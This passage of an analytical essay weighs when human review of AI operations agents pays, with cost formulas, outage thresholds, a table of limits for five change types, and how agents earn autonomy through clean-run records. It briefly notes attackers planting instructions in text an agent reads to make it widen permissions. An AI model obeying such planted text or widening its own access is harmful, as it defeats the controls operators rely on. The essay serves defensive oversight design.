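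Supporters of automatic checks can reply that the faulty program had passed both code review and testing, so human review had failed too. The snapshots that would have allowed a quick rollback weren't yet in use. Because the program worked through the prefixes gradually, an engineer could stop it with three-quarters of them untouched, whereas the 2025 changes had reached the whole network almost at once.

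That is a fair defence of staged changes, but not of automating the task. An employee who misread a request would probably have removed one customer's prefixes, not a thousand prefixes. Working by hand limited how fast a mistake could spread, and the new program removed that limit. Cloudflare now plans to restore a limit by adding a cut-off that stops withdrawals when they happen too fast or too widely. A cap of ten withdrawals an hour would have let through about eight before the engineer stepped in, but it would also slow down any customer who really wanted hundreds removed.

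## Setting limits by type of change

A cap on withdrawals limits one type of change, but a company that uses agents needs a limit for every type, from restarting a web server to deleting a database. People seem to set agents' autonomy mostly by habit. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

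### When review pays

Asking a person to approve a change is worth the cost when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *r*.

The left side is the average loss a review prevents: the chance that the change is wrong (*e*), times the detection rate (*d*), times the loss if a wrong change goes through (*L*). The right side is the cost of the review: the reviewer's time (*c*), plus the cost of waiting for an answer (*w*), plus the false rejection rate (*f*) times the cost of refusing a sound change (*r*).

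We assume that 2% of an agent's changes are wrong, that reviewers stop 45% of those, and that a review costs $5. The 45% is the rate volunteers achieved with the shortest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The $5 covers three minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The volunteers needed only 16 seconds per decision, so most of the three minutes is for getting back to interrupted work.

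If a wrong change would cost $500, the average loss without review is $10 per change. Review costs $5 per change and prevents $4.50 of that loss, so it doesn't pay. It breaks even when a wrong change would cost about $556. If reviewers also refuse 8.3% of sound changes and each of those refusals costs $20, the break-even point rises to about $736.

If a wrong change would cost $200,000, a $5 review is worth doing but isn't enough. It cuts the expected loss on each change by $1,800, to $2,200. A team that makes 100 such changes a year and reviews each one should still expect to lose $220,000.

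Making the change reversible would help more than review. A tested backup that cuts the loss from $200,000 to $5,000 lowers the expected loss from $4,000 to $100 before any review. That reduction is more than twice what the reviewers save. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule, but it doesn't account for the errors reviewers miss. In its simplest form, a company should review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review. The company would then review the $500 changes, because the expected harm of $10 exceeds the $5 cost of review, even though reviewers would prevent only $4.50 of that harm. The book's fuller version also accounts for how one unreviewed error can lead to others, which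 the rule above does not. For example, an agent that misreads a setting may base later changes on that mistake. For an agent whose expected harm is a third of the cost of review, the fuller version recommends reviewing about a fifth of actions instead of none.

### Estimating the terms

The error rate *e* has to include wrong changes that reviewers stopped, as well as those that caused a fault. Wrong changes should also be counted separately for each type of change.

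A team can measure *d* by planting mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends doing this regularly and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. It also gives an easily checked warning sign, a reviewer who never overrules an agent known to make errors.

Rough estimates of both numbers are enough. If reviewers stop 9 of 20 planted mistakes, the true detection rate could be from about 26% to 66%, which puts the break-even loss between $379 and $962. Losses from different changes vary by a factor of thousands, so most fall outside that range, and the answer for them is the same at either end of it.

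The loss *L* matters most and is the easiest to get wrong. It should be the average over all wrong changes of that type, including the rare disaster. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how uneven losses can be. Of 94 data centre outages in its survey, 43% cost less than $100,000, 37% cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and 20% cost more. If the averages in those three bands were $50,000, $400,000 and $3 million, the costliest fifth of outages would account for 78% of the money. A team that bases *L* on the incidents it remembers from last quarter has probably left that fifth out. (The amounts themselves don't carry over to changed settings, since power failures cause many data centre outages.)

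### When an outage costs money by the minute

Waiting costs almost nothing when the change is a cleanup of old files, but it can be the largest cost during an outage. Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) reports an average downtime cost of $15,000 a minute for companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest. New Relic (2025) reports a median of about $33,333 a minute for high-impact outages. Both firms sell monitoring software. Splunk's figure includes regulatory fines and ransom payments, which don't grow steadily with each minute of an outage. Lost revenue makes up just under a third of it, or nearly $5,000 a minute.

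The next table keeps the earlier assumptions, ignores wrong refusals, and gives the loss above which review pays.

| Cost of the outage | Answer in 30 seconds | Answer in 5 minutes | Answer in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is down | $556 | $556 | $556 |
| $50 a minute | $3,333 | $28,333 | $167,222 |
| $15,000 a minute | $834,000 | $8.3 million | $50 million |

At a very large company, waiting five minutes for approval makes sense only if a wrong repair could do more than $8 million of damage. At a small business, the threshold is about $28,000.

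These thresholds are too high if the agent's repairs often fail, because waiting costs nothing when the repair wouldn't have worked. If repairs work 60% of the time, about the rate the best agents achieved in Incident-Arena, the $8.3 million threshold falls to $5 million. The thresholds are also too high if the agent does new damage more than 2% of the time. If it does so 20% of the time, the $8.3 million threshold falls to about $830,000. An agent whose repair and damage rates haven't been measured is therefore a poor candidate for acting alone at 3 a.m., however expensive the outage.

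Ghanem proposes handling urgent changes with bounded autonomy, in which an accountable person sets limits in advance on what the agent may do without approval. Actions within those limits must be reversible in a time the company can tolerate. Any other action must wait for approval, even if it is urgent.

### Five changes

The limits below are for an online shop that loses $50 a minute when it is down. A stateless service keeps no data of its own, so any copy can replace any other.

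| Change | Can the shop undo it? | Blast radius | What an approver can see | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stateless service | Nothing to undo, though requests in progress fail | One service, or one copy if restarts are staggered | The service's name, but not whether a restart will help | Act alone, one copy at a time, with a cap on attempts |
| Roll back a release | Usually, unless the release changed the database's format | Everyone who uses the service | Both version numbers, and later fixes if the prompt lists them | Act alone during an outage if the database format is unchanged and no security fix is lost; otherwise ask |
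| Raise a capacity limit | Yes, apart from the money spent | The bill, and anything that shares the resource | The old and new numbers, but seldom the room left downstream | Act alone up to a fixed maximum and a daily budget; ask above it |
| Widen an access permission | The setting, yes; anything copied meanwhile, no | All the data and systems the permission covers | The exact permission, but not who will use it | A second person approves, a policy check bans public access, and the permission expires |
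| Migrate or delete a database | Only from a tested copy that the deletion can't reach | Every program and customer that needs the data | Often just an identifier or "1 to destroy" | The agent prepares; a person switches over or deletes, after a waiting period |

If a bad restart costs the shop $200, review saves $1.80, which is less than it costs. An approver can add little, because the only way to learn whether a restart helps is to try it. The main danger is repeated restarts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes, includes a cut-off that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs to the same object, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that triggered it. The agent should also save the logs before a restart, which can wipe evidence.

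A rollback can need different limits depending on when it is run. If a bad rollback loses $5,000, review saves $45 on average. That justifies the $5 cost of review on a quiet afternoon, but not during an outage, when a five-minute wait costs $255.

When an agent changes a capacity limit, a fixed maximum prevents most of the harm a reviewer would. Going from 10 servers to 12 might waste $400 if the change is wrong, so review would save $3.60 on average. Going to 1,000 could waste far more, but the maximum prevents that. The maximum must be based on what the rest of the system can handle. If each new server opens 50 connections to the orders database, the database may fail long before the budget runs out.

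The formula is weakest for changes that widen a permission, because its 2% error rate assumes that mistakes happen by chance. With a loss of $100,000, review saves $900 and leaves an expected loss of $1,100, but an attacker who can plant instructions in text the agent reads will try to cause this kind of change. Ghanem counts exposure to attackers as a separate reason for less autonomy, along with the lack of an independent check. Permission changes appeared in 24% of the agents' pull requests that extended existing infrastructure in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* A policy check has to pick them out of changes that otherwise look routine. An agent should never be able to widen its own permissions, since every other limit in the table depends on them.

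For a database worth $2 million to the shop, review saves an expected $18,000 per deletion but leaves an expected loss of $22,000, far too much to accept as routine. Splitting a migration into steps can avoid most of that loss. The agent copies the data to the new database and compares the two, a person switches the shop over, and the old database stays for a month. Until someone deletes the old database, the shop can switch back to it, although it would have to carry over any orders taken since the switch.

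*Containing the Autonomous Operator* sorts actions more coarsely. Its agents may read anything without asking. They may change development systems on their own, must notify somebody when they change staging, and need approval for every change to production. But they need approval to delete anything in development or staging, and can't delete anything in production. Separating the environments makes sense, because the same restart has a much smaller *L* on a test system. But treating all production changes alike means that an engineer gets the same kind of request for a restart as for a new permission, and restarts are far more common. The paper's approval rule is worth copying whatever limits a company chooses. Each approval applies to one exact command and expires, so an agent can't use it for a different action.

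### Earning autonomy

The 2% in these examples is an assumption. An agent can replace it with a record, in stages.

In shadow operation, the agent proposes a change for each real incident or request but doesn't carry it out, and the team compares its proposals with what the engineers did. This is safe and can begin immediately. But if the agent proposes a rollback and the engineer restarts the service instead, nobody finds out whether the rollback would have worked. The engineer's answer can also be wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google have experts check a varied sample of incidents, then use the result to correct for errors in software-generated labels.

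Next, the agent carries out changes that a person has approved. A run counts as clean only if the agent's original proposal was right. If an engineer had to correct the target first, the run counts as a failure, even if the service came back. A team should also wait before counting a run as clean, so that delayed problems, such as a broken nightly report, have time to appear.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific computing that is at this stage. The agent can freely edit files in the user's own project but needs approval to submit any job. The developers plan to lift this requirement for one class of action at a time, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, once there is evidence that the agent can do it reliably without human correction.

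Teams have to keep separate records for each type of action, because 10,000 successful restarts are no evidence of how an agent handles permissions. Many teams have no records at all. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited agents' actions.

How many clean runs are enough? If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 runs, that is

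0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

so an agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean runs, a team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3/*n*. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to get below 0.1%. One failure along the way doesn't end the trial but does lengthen it, to about 470 runs for the 1% limit.

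Even an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300, so the test can reject a good agent. The calculation also assumes that future work resembles past work. If the 300 restarts all happened on quiet weekdays, they are weak evidence of how the agent will perform during a sale.

### Why a clean record can't clear a database deletion

A 1% limit on the failure rate is good enough for a restart that might cost $200, because the expected loss is at most $2. For the $2 million database, the expected loss could still be as high as $20,000 per deletion after the same 300 clean runs.

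To show that the expected loss from an unreviewed change is below the $5 cost of a review, a team needs about 3 × *L*/5 clean runs. The frequencies in this table are invented:

| Change | Loss if wrong | Clean runs needed | How often it happens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | $200 | 120 | 10 a day | 12 days |
| Capacity, within the maximum | $400 | 240 | 2 a day | 4 months |
| Rollback, nothing down | $5,000 | 3,000 | 5 a week | 11.5 years |
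| Wider permission | $100,000 | 60,000 | 10 a week | 115 years |
| Database deletion | $2,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 2 a month | 50,000 years |

This standard is stricter than the rule for when review is worth its cost, because it compares autonomy with a reviewer who catches every error. If the reviewer caught only 45% of errors, all the figures would fall by about half, but the last two would still be too high to reach. A rollback during an outage would need far fewer clean runs, about 59, because a review then costs $255 instead of $5.

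An agent needs the longest track record for changes where a mistake would cause the largest losses, but these changes are rare, so that record builds most slowly. A company can clear an agent to make them only by reducing the possible loss, for example with a tested backup or a delay before a deletion takes effect.

Aircraft makers face the same problem and have a partial solution. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that about 1,000 test flights can't justify confidence in the hundreds of millions of flights an aircraft type may make. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months with a small fleet, and those flights then support confidence in the next six months with a larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for driverless cars,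 in which the size of each stage depends on how much the record so far can support. An agent could likewise start by restarting one minor service and move on to more important ones. This approach doesn't work for deleting the shop's only orders database, because that can't be done in stages.

### What a new model does to the record

Clean runs are evidence about the particular model, instructions and tools that produced them. A new version may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurements whenever a company changes the model, the vendor or the fine-tuning. At Google, a new release of an agent must first pass the nightly tests on recent incidents.

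Discarding the whole record would also be wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of a driverless car's record still counts after a change of season. In their example, if an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 winter trips without a failure count as about 120 in summer. More winter trips add less and less evidence about summer, because the remaining doubt is about whether the seasons are comparable.

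That example keeps the car's software the same, and the researchers leave software updates for later work. Applying the 12% figure to a new language model would be rash. A sensible team would carry over less, or nothing, until it had tested the new version. The record of everything outside the model still applies. If the limit on servers held, the backups restored and the cut-off worked, they should do so whichever model sends the request.

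Much of the evidence lost when the model changes can also be replaced quickly. A team that saved the logs from its past 300 incidents can have the new model propose fixes for all of them in an afternoon. Like shadow operation, this doesn't test what happens when the fixes are carried out, so some approved runs should follow. Rare actions are affected most because they build up few runs before the model changes again. If a vendor releases a new model every three months, an action that happens once a week gets about 13 runs under each.

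### What each view would dispute

People who want read-only agents would object to the table's first three rows. Their best argument is that the limits depend on *e*, which few companies have measured for live repairs. If 20% of restarts were wrong instead of 2%, review would save $18 per restart and be worth doing. They would add that anyone who tricks the agent could use its permission to restart a service. The staggered restarts and the cap on attempts limit the damage this could do but don't eliminate it. The objection weakens as a company builds up its own record, at least for cheap changes.

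Supporters of approval would say the formula leaves out accountability. An auditor who requires two people for every production change won't accept $1.80 as a reason for an exception. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Supporters could also object that the 45% came from volunteers with a bad prompt. At the best display's 75.8%, review would pay for itself above about $330 instead of $556, which would justify it for the $400 capacity change but still not for the restart.

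Supporters of bounded autonomy would find the last two rows too strict. They would question why a person should approve a permission that covers one service, expires in an hour and has passed a policy check, when reviewers miss more than half of what is wrong. A narrow enough permission might reduce the loss from $100,000 to $500, and by the formula, review would then not be worth its cost, provided no attacker is involved. They could make the same case for deleting a database that has a tested backup and a 48-hour delay. But at a loss of $5,000, review still saves $45 and costs $5, and the deletion can wait until a reviewer is available.
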